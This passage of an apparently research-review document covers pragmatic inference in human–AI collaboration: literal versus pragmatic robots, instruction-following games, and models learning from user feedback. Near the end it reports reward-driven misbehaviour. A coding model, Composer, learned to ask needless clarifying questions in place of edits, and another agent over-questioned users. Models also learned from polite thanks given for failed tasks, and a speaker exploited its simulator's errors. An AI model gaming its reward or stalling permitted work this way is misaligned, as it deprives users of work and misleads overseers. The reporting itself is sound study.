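|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.25 |

### Why the payoffs fall in this order

Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in every game in which user and robot share a payoff. Write H₀ for the literal user and R₀ for the literal robot, which is the best possible partner for H₀. The pedagogic user, H₁, does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. The pragmatic robot, R₁, is the best possible partner for H₁. If U is the payoff, then:

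U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best partner for H₁, so replacing it with R₀ can't help. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when the robot is R₀. The third holds because R₀ is the best partner for H₀, so replacing it with R₁ can't help.

The proof doesn't require the user to be a good teacher, but it has limited bearing on which robot to build. The two mismatched pairs in the ranking have different users, and the literal robot comes out ahead partly because its user is more helpful. Designers can choose the robot but not the user, so they need to compare the two robots with the same user. The pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal robot with a pedagogic user, but no better with a literal user.

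The ranking does favour the literal robot if the designer cares only about the worst case, since both robots do worst with a literal user. Otherwise the choice depends on how common each kind of user is. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot saves 0.056 with each pedagogic user and loses 0.083 with each literal one, so it is better if more than 60% of users are pedagogic.

### When people were trying to teach

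Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. Each robot began by treating the eight sets of rules as equally likely, then watched a path and guessed the most probable set. The literal robot assumed that people usually choose the moves that earn the most points. The pragmatic robot assumed that they also value each increase in a literal robot's belief in the true rules. It used settings that earlier work had tuned to fit human demonstrations.

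As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot with literal users did significantly worse than the literal robot with pedagogic users. But with people who had been asked to teach, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage with these people, and it did have one when Milli and Dragan replaced them with simulated users who followed the pedagogic model.

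The proof's first step fails here because the pragmatic robot is the best partner for a teacher who behaves like the model, and real teachers didn't. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of them were acting literally. In the teaching condition, the pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70.0% of people. In the other condition, the literal model fitted better for 89.7%.

They then simulated users who followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time, and the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%. In another simulation, users switched between teaching and simply doing the task from one move to the next. When every user taught on half of the moves, the rate that best fit the group as a whole, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. When each user taught at an individual rate estimated from a real person, its accuracy fell to 90% again. The literal robot's accuracy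 hardly changed in either simulation.

Variation between people therefore explains only some of the pragmatic robot's difficulty, because even at 90% the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one. People must have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify, and the two researchers consider this the stronger reason to prefer a literal robot. They also suggest putting less effort into robots that expect teaching and more into robots that are easy to teach.

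### Better predictions, worse inferences

The pragmatic robot did no better when its model of people was the mixture of teaching and doing, even though the mixture predicted people's moves far better than either model alone. Milli and Dragan point out that predicting what someone will do and inferring what they want are different tasks, and that a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

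Their proof uses nine invented observations. The user has goal A or goal B and can go left, take the middle path or go right. The last two columns give the probability each model assigns to the action, given the goal.

| Goal | Action | Times observed | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A | Middle | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | Middle | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | Right | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

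The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the nine observations four times as probable as the second model does. Its advantage comes from the four observations in which the user went right. But going right reveals goal B under either model, so predicting it well doesn't help a robot infer the goal.

The robot needs help only when the user takes the middle path. If it considers the two goals equally likely beforehand, the first model leaves it at 50% each time, so the probability of getting all three cases right is 1/8, or 0.125. The second model gives goal B a probability of 2/3. The probability of getting all three right is then 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148. (Milli and Dragan print one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the result.)

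However, the example depends on the robot's mistaken starting belief that the two goals were equally common. Goal B was twice as common as goal A in the data, and the second model compensates for this error. If the robot had known the true proportions, the first model would have scored 0.148 and the second only 0.128. The general point still holds, because a model can predict well by capturing habits that reveal nothing about the goal. For example, it might correctly predict how often people double back but not which tiles they avoid.

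### A user who cannot get the right shape

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic robot with a case in which the literal robot leaves the user powerless. A user and a robot are building a shape from four blocks and have already stacked two. A wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while a tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The user places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect one loses one.

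Suppose the user wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that a user who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, while one who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, since the two remaining blocks can go on in either order. If its belief in the wide shape was *b* beforehand, it is now:

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is a ceiling, because assuming a more rational user can't raise it further. When *b* is 0.25, the robot's belief rises only to 0.4. It still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape.

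The user's only other option is to put the third block on top. This convinces the robot that the tall shape is the goal, so it adds the missing block at the side. If *b* starts below a third, the user gets the tall shape whatever they do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning the user can't correct it within that step.

A pragmatic robot avoids the problem by considering how a user would deal with a literal robot. Suppose the user expects a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes, choosing moves by a rule like the speaker's in the Rational Speech Act model, with α = 1. When *b* = 0.25, the user's expected scores are as follows.

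| User's move | User wants the wide shape | User wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A user who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put the block on top, because the robot will then be certain of the goal and less likely to make a mistake. A fully rational user therefore puts a block at the side only if the goal is the wide shape. The pragmatic robot infers this, so when it sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape rises from 0.25 to 1.

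Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's user is pedagogic only in a limited sense, because the user cares only about the blocks, whereas the demonstrators in Milli and Dragan's model gain directly from an increase in the robot's belief. As in Morris and Yurovsky's word game, a user can inform a partner just to get the task done.

The pragmatic robot also needs little information in this example. It adds a block at the side whether the user has put one at the side or on top, completing the wide shape in the first case and the tall shape in the second. A robot that had no model of the user and always added a block at the side would make the same moves. The example therefore shows that leaving the decision to the user is valuable and doesn't always require sophisticated inference.

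### What the proof requires

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the user and robot an optimal strategy, but only under certain conditions. Every goal must have its own signal, so that the best actions for one goal are never the best for another. Sending the signal must not reduce the reward below what the pair could get if the robot knew the goal from the start. The user and robot must both be close to perfectly rational, and the user must know what the robot believed beforehand.

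The block game meets the first two conditions, but many tasks would not. In the word game, teaching a name lowered the current turn's score whenever pointing used up fewer points. A user whose informative action is slow or expensive faces a similar trade-off, which the proof doesn't cover.

The requirement of rationality is demanding because the user's reason to signal depends on the robot's mistakes. If the user in the block game expects α to be 10, so that the robot rarely errs, the advantage of signalling the tall shape shrinks from 0.56 points to 0.04. If the user's own choices follow the same rule, also with α at 10, a user who wants the tall shape puts the block on top over 99% of the time with the more erratic robot, but only 59% of the time with the more reliable one. In the latter case, a pragmatic robot that relies on the signal will often be misled.

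Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the user does, and so gives the user more control, even if its model of the user is inaccurate. But this control helps only if the user exercises it. The average scores in the block game, with *b* still at 0.25 and robots that make no mistakes, are as follows.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
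|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic user | 1.5 | 2 |
| Literal user | 1.5 | 1.25 |

These scores follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, in which the pairing of a pragmatic robot with a literal user comes last. But the pragmatic robot scores 0.5 more than the literal robot with a pedagogic user and only 0.25 less with a literal one, so it is the better choice if more than a third of users are pedagogic. In the grass example the threshold was 60%. The theorem is correct in both games, but it doesn't determine which robot to use in either.

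The pragmatic robot has a further advantage if the user can learn. Someone who wanted the tall shape and got the wide one can put a block on top next time. With the literal robot, a user who wants the wide shape has no better move to discover. This is the strongest part of the reply, since Milli and Dragan's ranking treats the user's behaviour as fixed. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only with calculations, and the pragmatic robot had trouble with real people in the tile experiment.

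### Speakers who leave things out

A robot could also start with one assumption about its user and change it when things go wrong. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) uses written building instructions to test whether language models do this. An instruction might ask for three green blocks and then for a "yellow stack" beside them, without giving its height. Builders normally assume that the missing height or colour matches the one just mentioned.

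The builder works with two speakers in turn. Each gives 20 instructions and leaves out a colour or number in 12 of them. The pragmatic speaker does this only when the usual assumption is correct. With the literal speaker, the assumption is wrong in eight of the 12 cases. This speaker is more careless than literal in the sense of the grass example. After each attempt, the builder sees the structure the speaker had in mind.

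Bila and colleagues tested three models from 2025. In one version of the task, the models rated their confidence after building. In the other, they gained 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for an incorrect one, and could give up 5 points to ask one question per instruction.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the usual assumption, pragmatic speaker | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
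| Made the usual assumption, literal speaker | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Questions to the pragmatic speaker | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
| Questions to the literal speaker | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Correct structures when questions were allowed | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |

All the models kept making the assumption, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini made it less often with the literal speaker. GPT-5.1's confidence also fell by 0.6 points on a four-point scale, Gemini's by 0.28 and Claude's by only 0.1. Confidence in complete instructions stayed high with both speakers, so the models did not lose confidence in everything the literal speaker wrote.

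A builder who keeps making the assumption may still have learned about the speakers. With the literal speaker, the missing colour matched the previous one a third of the time. Otherwise it was one of four other colours, each with about a one-in-six chance if they were equally common. The usual assumption was therefore still the best guess for a builder who had to choose a colour. A builder who has learned about the speakers should ask the less reliable one more questions rather than abandon the assumption.

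The scoring makes asking worthwhile whenever the assumption has less than a 75% chance of being right. Assuming no other mistakes, a builder would earn 180 points over the 24 incomplete instructions by asking only the literal speaker, 120 by always asking, and 80 by never asking. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, even though its confidence ratings had distinguished between the speakers most clearly. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every omission, and Claude asked the literal speaker only slightly more often than the other speaker. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, the models said the literal speaker left out more information, but both had left out the same amount.

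*The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026) reports in full an experiment in which 80 people had played the confidence version of the game. They also kept making the usual assumption. They deliberately tried a different colour or height on only about 6% of incomplete instructions, though more often with the literal speaker. Their confidence fell as they worked with that speaker and rose with the pragmatic one. Some of their distrust carried over to the next speaker, though less strongly than Gemini's did.

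Participants could also type questions, though they knew nobody would answer. Half of them asked at least one, and together they asked the literal speaker 297 questions and the pragmatic speaker 220. People thus adjusted their questions to the speaker more clearly than the models did. The comparison is not quite fair, because people only had to do a little typing to ask a question, whereas the models lost half the value of a correct structure.

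Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, found the same pattern in a reference game with 96 people. When the speaker was literal, listeners mostly kept choosing the item that a pragmatic speaker would have meant, but grew less confident. Their choice was sensible here too, since it was right two-thirds of the time even with the literal speaker.

Telling people outright that a speaker is literal has a different effect. In another of Mayn's experiments, the speaker was a simple program that picked any true description at random. The description fitted two items, one of which the program could also have described another way. The other item was therefore twice as likely to be the right one, by the same reasoning that leads the literal robot to 2/3 on the grass. But at least 65% of participants in each condition rated the two items equally likely.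 They stopped reading an intention into the description, but they also ignored what the program could have said instead.

People sometimes drop an inference after seeing how a speaker behaves. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews eye-tracking studies of how listeners respond to an adjective such as "tall". Listeners normally look early toward a tall object that has a shorter counterpart, because the speaker would otherwise have little reason to mention height. In one study, this early looking was no longer detectable when the speaker had been using too many adjectives, too few, or the wrong names. Those listeners could wait for the noun, but a builder with an incomplete instruction still has to pick a colour.

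## People instructing followers and machines that learn

The speakers in Bila and colleagues' building task kept the same habits however the builder responded. Real users learn what a follower can do and adjust their instructions to match. If the follower is also learning, each is adapting to a partner that is changing.

Much of the evidence comes from CerealBar, a game that Suhr, Yan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions*. A leader and a follower walk around a virtual landscape, collecting cards. Three cards make a set if no two share a colour, shape or number of shapes. Each set earns the pair a point and some extra turns. The leader sees the whole landscape but can take only a few steps per turn. The follower can take more steps but sees only what is ahead, and can't reply to the leader. The leader plans the sets, collects some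 of the cards and types instructions for the rest. One leader, for example, told the follower to pick up the yellow hearts and run on toward a bush, because there were three green stars on the other side of it.

The leader knows where the cards are, but this knowledge is useless in the next game because the landscape is different. A follower can still get better at carrying out instructions, and a leader can get better at judging how much to ask for.

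### Why experienced leaders write more

In *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following*, Effenberger, Yan and colleagues (2021) examined 795 games between Mechanical Turk workers, who were randomly assigned to lead or follow in each game. They divided the games into ten periods. From the first to the last, the mean score rose from 3.8 to 12.3, and the average instruction grew from 11.9 to 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

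Tangram descriptions got shorter instead. A tangram description only has to get the matcher to pick one figure, so its benefit, in the terms of the Rational Speech Act model, is fixed, and more common ground between the partners can only reduce its cost. A CerealBar leader can also increase the benefit of an instruction by asking the follower to do more.

Leaders did ask for more in each instruction over time. The average instruction covered about 1.14 cards that the follower selected or deselected in the first period and about 1.28 in the last (0.88 and 0.78 instructions per card). Leaders used more conjunctions to join tasks together, such as telling the follower to get one card, then turn around and get another. The shortest route for carrying out an instruction also grew, from 6.7 steps to 8.0. Leaders used about 1.8 words per step in both periods, so instructions grew roughly in line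 with the work they described.

A longer instruction is worthwhile only if the follower can manage it. If a follower handles each card correctly 70% of the time, an instruction covering two cards succeeds in full only 49% of the time. At 90% per card, it succeeds 81% of the time. CerealBar's followers became more reliable, taking 2.4 unnecessary steps per instruction in the last period, down from 3.7 in the first. Leaders didn't start queuing more instructions at once, as they could have if they were relying on better planning instead.

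Leaders also had less to shorten than people describing tangrams. Players already know what a pond is, and "one green circle" is about as short as a description of that card can be. Effenberger and colleagues found no significant development of private names. The number of words per card rose from 9.9 at the start to a peak of 11.8, then fell to 10.7 in the later periods. They compare this fall with the shortening in reference games, but it undid only part of the earlier rise.

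Scores may have improved partly because weaker players were no longer counted. Partway through, the organisers split the workers into a junior and a senior pool, and put those who had done well into the senior one. Effenberger and colleagues left out the junior games so that newcomers wouldn't obscure the effects of experience.

Leaders didn't necessarily need a learner model of each partner. Workers played both roles, so many leaders knew from experience what a follower can see and do, which is enough to judge how much to ask of a typical experienced player.

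### Simpler instructions for a machine

Suhr and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of human games and had people lead it. Leaders weren't told whether their follower was a person or a program, but they said it was easy to tell.

| | Human follower | Machine follower |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 105 | 109 |
| Average score | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Average length of an instruction, in tokens | 12.3 | 8.5 |
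| Different words used | 1,037 | 578 |

Leaders used shorter instructions and a smaller vocabulary with the machine, although games with fewer points are also shorter and leave less text in which new words can appear. A general rule such as "keep it simple for computers" would explain most of this. But at least one leader found a strategy that suited this particular follower. Unlike a human follower, the program had access to the whole landscape, and the leader began naming cards without giving directions. The leader may have worked out that the program had this access, or may just have noticed that directions made no difference.

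### Turning approval into a reward

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) let leaders train the machine follower during play by pressing one button to approve of its actions and another to disapprove, as often as they liked. The follower had already learned from 8,790 instructions in human games. Unlike the 2019 program, it saw only part of the landscape.

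The first problem was to decide which action a user had meant. Suhr and Artzi counted each approval as +1 and each disapproval as −1, and allowed 0.2 seconds for the user to react. The reward for action *i* is then:

rᵢ = sign of Σ fⱼ, over all signals with tᵢ < uⱼ − 0.2 ≤ tᵢ₊₁

Here fⱼ is the signal, uⱼ is when the user pressed the button, and tᵢ is when the action began. If the follower turns left at 10.0 seconds and steps forward at 11.0, and the user disapproves at 11.1, the disapproval counts against the turn.

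About 63% of actions received feedback in this way. But a user may wait to see where the follower is heading, so a single press can apply to several actions. Suhr and Artzi therefore gave most unrewarded actions the reward of the next rewarded one, if that came within eight actions. This raised the share of rewarded actions to 82%, and the rewards were still wrong only about 7% of the time.

After each round of games, they retrained the follower on everything collected so far. Each rewarded action changes the network's weights by an amount proportional to:

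c · r · ∇ log π(a | x, o)

π is the probability that the network gives to action *a*, given the instruction *x* and the view *o*. The symbol ∇ log π stands for the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. An approved action moves the weights in that direction, and a disapproved one moves them the opposite way. The factor *c* is the action's probability now divided by its probability when the follower took it, with a maximum of 1. As a disapproved action becomes rare, *c* shrinks, so training stops pushing against a mistake that the follower hardly ever makes any more.

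Over eleven rounds, users played 3,368 games and wrote 46,573 instructions. The average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3, and the follower went from carrying out 66.7% of instructions correctly to 82.1%. Most of the improvement came in the first six rounds. The final average score was still less than half that of experienced human pairs.

A second experiment compared ways of training. A follower that started with about a quarter of the human recordings carried out 34.8% of instructions correctly at first and 64.2% after five rounds. When Suhr and Artzi discarded the disapprovals, the follower learned more slowly. They also found that feedback was about as useful for training as recordings of people playing the game.

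In this sort of teaching, the user waits for the follower to act and then judges the action, much as a tangram director can wait for the matcher to hesitate. The user doesn't need to estimate what the learner knows, but does need to recognise a mistake, which is easy in CerealBar because the leader can see everything.

It is less clear why users gave feedback. The follower didn't change during a game, so approving a step couldn't improve the current score. Users knew that their feedback would train later versions, and those who played again would benefit from a better partner, like the players who taught words in Morris and Yurovsky's game. They may also have seen feedback as part of a paid job.

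### Who improved, the agent or the users?

The follower's score could rise because users learned to write instructions it could follow, even if the follower itself learned nothing. To check, Suhr and Artzi ran the first version of the follower alongside the final version after the last round. Users didn't know which one they had.

| Share of instructions carried out correctly | First version | Final version |
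|---|---|---|
| Users in the first round | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Users after the last round | 70.4% | 83.6% |

The first version hadn't changed, so Suhr and Artzi attribute its improvement of 3.7 percentage points to the users. That is about a fifth of the total 16.9-point improvement. The figure is rough because with a sample of 400 instructions, chance alone could shift the result by a few points.

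The table also lacks a result for the final follower paired with people who had never played with the earlier versions. That result is needed because users had spent ten rounds adapting to better and better followers, and some of their new habits may have helped only with the later ones. Without it, the comparison counts any such benefit as an improvement in the follower.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the improvement from a better image generator came from people changing their prompts. In December 2023, they asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. People using DALL-E 3 produced closer copies. When the researchers gave DALL-E 3 the prompts written for DALL-E 2, they got 51% of that gain. The other 49% came from people writing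 different prompts for DALL-E 3.

This method attributes any benefit that requires both a better model and better prompts to users, whereas Suhr and Artzi's attributes it to the agent. The difference between 49% and a fifth is therefore only weak evidence that users adapt more to image generators than to card-collecting agents.

CerealBar users changed what they asked for as well as how they phrased it. Their instructions stayed at about 8.6 tokens, but the share that covered exactly one card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, and the share that covered several fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Leaders with human followers had done the reverse. The machine still got nearly one instruction in five wrong, and a wrongly selected card can spoil everything that comes after it, so it was poorly suited to carrying out a chain of tasks.

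### Teaching a computer a language from nothing

The CerealBar follower could already interpret some English. In *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) had people teach a computer that could not interpret any language at first. In their game, SHRDLURN, the player sees stacks of coloured blocks and a picture, hidden from the computer, of how they should look. Only the computer can move the blocks, so the player types a message, and the computer lists the arrangements it could produce, starting with the one it ranks as most likely to be right. The player scrolls down to the intended one and selects it.

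Internally, the computer has a small set of commands that it can combine, such as removing the top block from every stack with red on top. It scores each command *z* against the message *x*:

p(z | x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, z))

φ lists pairings between pieces of the message and pieces of the command, such as the word "red" with the colour red, and θ gives each pairing a weight. When the player selects an arrangement, the computer adjusts the weights so that the commands leading to it become more probable. The player never sees the commands, and several may produce the same arrangement. If the leftmost stack is also the only red one, a single choice can't show which of the two the player meant.

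Each of 100 players started with an untrained computer and completed 50 tasks. Twenty-two never taught it a language. They typed messages like "how are you" and found the right arrangement by scrolling past an average of 21.6 options per message, compared with 7.4 for the other players. Like a player in the word game who always points, they repeated the same effort every time instead of teaching the computer to understand them.

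The most successful players wrote short messages with consistent words and word order. Others made learning harder without realising it. Three left out the spaces, so the computer treated "orangeonorangerightmost" as a single new word. Players who described the finished arrangement, instead of the action that would produce it, also did badly.

Many players improved as they went along. One player's "Remove the red ones" became "Remove red", though tangram directors also drop words just to save effort. Some players stopped using both "remove" and "discard" and kept only "remove". This is better evidence that players were adapting to the learner, because it saves no typing but gives the computer one fewer word to learn. However, people also tend to repeat a word that has just worked.

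Wang and colleagues noticed that the computer made a mistake people usually avoid. After learning "remove red", it interpreted "remove cyan" as the same command because both messages contain "remove". They therefore added a pragmatic listener, which accounts for what else the player could have said. In their example, the literal listener gives "remove red" an 80% chance of meaning the red command and "remove cyan" a 60% chance. A player who wants the red blocks gone would then choose "remove cyan" with a probability of only 0.6/(0.8 + 0.6), or 43%. A player who wants the cyan blocks gone would choose it with a probability of 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2), or 67%. The pragmatic listener rescales these figures to interpret the message.

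| What "remove cyan" means | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Remove red blocks | 60% | 24% |
| Remove cyan blocks | 20% | 38% |
| Something else | 20% | 38% |

The pragmatic listener still doesn't know what "cyan" means, but it has stopped assuming that it means red.

Wang and colleagues ran both listeners on the recorded messages and counted how often each one's first guess was right. For the ten best players, pragmatic inference raised accuracy from 48.6% to 52.8%. The paper's averages imply that it made almost no difference for the other groups, with accuracy going from 47.0% to 46.8% for players ranked 11th to 20th and from 21.7% to 21.8% for the bottom half. It lowered accuracy for some of the less successful players. One would expect this from the dispute over whether a robot should assume that its user is teaching, since the inference works only if the user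 chooses words consistently. The players never used the pragmatic version themselves, so the experiment can't show whether they would have learned to take advantage of it.

### A robot that asks for the words it lacks

A SHRDLURN player has to work out from a list of wrong answers what the computer has misunderstood. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot, built in the early 2010s, that instead stops and asks about any word it can't connect to something it has seen or done. The robot has a camera and an arm for moving foam blocks around a table.

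For example, if the instructor tells the robot to store the orange triangle, the robot may not know "orange" or "store". It first asks what kind of property orange is, and learns that it is a colour. It then asks what storing something is meant to achieve. The instructor replies that the triangle should be in the pantry, and if the robot doesn't know "in", it asks about that too. The robot keeps its unfinished questions in a stack and returns to each one when it has the answer it needs. Finally, it asks for the steps, such as picking up the triangle and putting it down in the pantry.

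In one test, the robot began without any of the 15 words it would need, and the first command led to 24 exchanges. After more commands, it could act on the instruction alone. It also asked for more help with harder concepts, needing about 13 examples to learn a shape but only one for a colour.

Mohan and colleagues point out that an instructor would otherwise have to keep track of what the robot has learned. Their robot does the tracking itself, so even an instructor with no model of the learner can give the right lesson next. But the robot can detect only some gaps in its knowledge. It easily detects a missing word, but if it has learned the wrong meaning for "near", nothing prompts it to ask. In the tests, the robot had to be corrected when it gave a wrong answer. Mohan and colleagues also assumed that instructors would rarely make mistakes.

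### What has changed

Today's language models don't have to learn the word "orange" from their users. Users can still teach them, but mostly about what a particular person wants and what the model has just got wrong.

People also seem to rely on models to infer more. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving it implicit. These users may be saying less because ChatGPT can infer the rest, whereas CerealBar leaders simplified their instructions because the system could interpret so little. The comparison can't show whether individuals changed their habits or newer users write differently.

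Models can now learn from what users say next in an ordinary conversation, without approval buttons. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the fact that a model can often correct its answer once it has seen the user's complaint. They show the model the follow-up message *o* along with the original request *x*, and compare the probability of each word *yᵢ* in the original answer with and without it:

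Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier words) ]

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of one of the extra words from 50% to 10%, that word's score is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and training makes the word less likely in future. A follow-up on an unrelated subject barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

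After training on 14,000 real conversations, the small open model Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models respond to general requests. A smaller version, Qwen3-4B, improved by 8.2 points but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. The conversations were old ones with other models, so the users can't have been trying to teach Qwen. They just wanted a better answer, but Qwen still learned from their corrections. The method cannot tell a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behaviour, as Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge.

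The gap between rounds of training has also shrunk. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the coding tool Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In tests that ran versions side by side, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Running the versions at the same time, as in Suhr and Artzi's final comparison, avoids mistaking a general change in users' habits for an improvement in the model.

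Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward depended partly on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This continued until the developers changed the reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem. Training an agent on tasks that required it to question a simulated user led it to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations, and the developers added penalties to discourage this. When Mohan and colleagues' robot asked about a word, the instructor could be sure that the robot didn't know it, but a model trained on rewards may ask a question only because asking has been rewarded before.

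Users' reactions can mislead a model too. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models work on tasks for simulated users by day and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed successful. In an online shopping task, one version of the program that interpreted users' reactions counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after learning from their own failures. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with that version did nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes, but they then slowly got worse.

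Interpreting reactions better didn't help in a customer service task, where the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The program interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose as examples to learn from were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

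## Training a model to speak so that its listener understands

The CerealBar followers and the block-moving computer had to understand what people told them. Training a model to speak requires evidence of whether a listener will understand it, which its words alone don't provide. Researchers have used three sources: a prediction of what the listener will do, the behaviour of real people, and the guesses of another model in simulated games.

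### Checking a draft against a predicted listener

A speaker that can predict its listener's response can check its words before saying them. In *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, Takmaz, Brandizzi and colleagues (2023) built such a speaker for listeners who know only one topic. They took 41,340 descriptions of photographs from PhotoBook, a collection of written chats in which pairs of people worked out which photographs they had in common. Each description is of one photograph in a set of six similar ones. They sorted the photographs into five topics (appliances, food, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and vehicles), then trained the speaker on all five and each listener on just one.

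This creates a severe knowledge asymmetry. Given descriptions written by people, the listeners chose the right photograph 83% of the time within their own topic and 19% outside it. Guessing would give about 17%.

The speaker is a neural network that turns the photographs and the target into a list of numbers, its initial state *h*, and then writes a description from that state. A second network, the simulator, has learned from a listener's past choices to predict which photograph that kind of listener will pick. Before the speaker commits to a description, the program runs through a loop:

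1. The speaker writes a draft from *h*.
2. The simulator predicts which photograph the listener would choose.
3. If the prediction is the target, the speaker uses the draft.
4. If not, the program adjusts *h* to reduce the simulator's error, and the speaker writes a new draft.

In its simplest form, the adjustment is:

h ← h − η · ∇ₕ [ −log P(target | photographs, draft, h) ]

P is the probability that the simulator assigns to the target, and the part in square brackets is the error, which is 2.3 when P is 10% and 0.5 when P is 60%. ∇ₕ is how the error changes as *h* changes, and η sets the size of the step. A draft is made of separate words, which don't change smoothly with *h*, so the simulator also takes *h* as a direct input so that ∇ₕ can be calculated.

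The loop stops after a fixed number of attempts. The speaker's weights don't change, so adapting to a listener who knows only about food doesn't damage the speaker's ability to talk about vehicles.

Takmaz and colleagues compared this speaker with one that had no simulator and one whose simulator predicted a listener who knew all five topics.

| Listener's accuracy | No simulator | Simulator of a listener who knows every topic | Simulator of the actual kind of listener |
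|---|---|---|---|
| Within the listener's topic | 52.3% | 65.1% | 71.8% |
| Outside the listener's topic | 19.1% | 19.1% | 26.7% |

Checking drafts against a listener who knows everything made the descriptions more informative, but they didn't help a listener who didn't know the words. Outside that listener's topic, only a model of that kind of listener helped, and the listener was still wrong almost three times out of four.

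The speaker's own language was partly to blame, since without a simulator its descriptions worked much less well than people's, even within the listener's topic. The loop may also have exploited the simulator's mistakes. The simulator correctly predicted about 73% of listeners' choices outside their topic, but because the speaker keeps rewriting until the simulator predicts success, it will tend to find drafts for which that prediction is wrong.

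Some adapted descriptions were very odd. For a picture of a salad and a listener who knew only indoor scenes, the speaker produced "must bookshelves in the salad?" For a pink food truck and a listener who knew only food, it produced "pink donuts", which mentions things visible in the picture. Successful descriptions contained more words from the listener's topic, fewer from the picture's topic, and more words that people learn early in life. After three adjustments, a simple classifier could identify the listener's topic from *h* almost perfectly, but *h* contained less information about the picture's topic, which may be why the descriptions matched the pictures less closely. Takmaz and colleagues tested the descriptions only on artificial listeners, and acknowledge that people might not understand them.

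This speaker has a learner model but doesn't teach. Isaacs and Clark's experts supplied the names that novices lacked, whereas this speaker avoids words its listener doesn't know. It also doesn't have to assess its listener, because the researchers specify the kind of listener in advance. The listener's network never changes, so the listener couldn't have learned the word "truck" even if the speaker had explained it.

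### Watching people carry out instructions

A speaker can also learn from what people do with its words. In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) reversed the roles in CerealBar, so that a program led and a person followed. A fixed procedure planned which cards the follower should collect and by what route, and a neural network wrote the instruction. The network first learned from 7,147 examples from games between people. After each instruction, followers saw the route they had taken and answered two yes-or-no questions: whether they had followed every part and found everything correct, and whether the instruction was grammatical and well written.

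An instruction can be useful for training even when the follower does the wrong thing. Suppose the plan is to collect two red stars, but the program writes "get the red star by the pond". The follower collects one star and answers yes to both questions. The instruction fits the follower's route, though not the plan, so the program adds it to the training data as a good instruction for that route. If the follower's actions match the plan, the program also counts the instruction as a good one for the plan. If the follower answers no to either question, the program counts it as a bad one for the plan.

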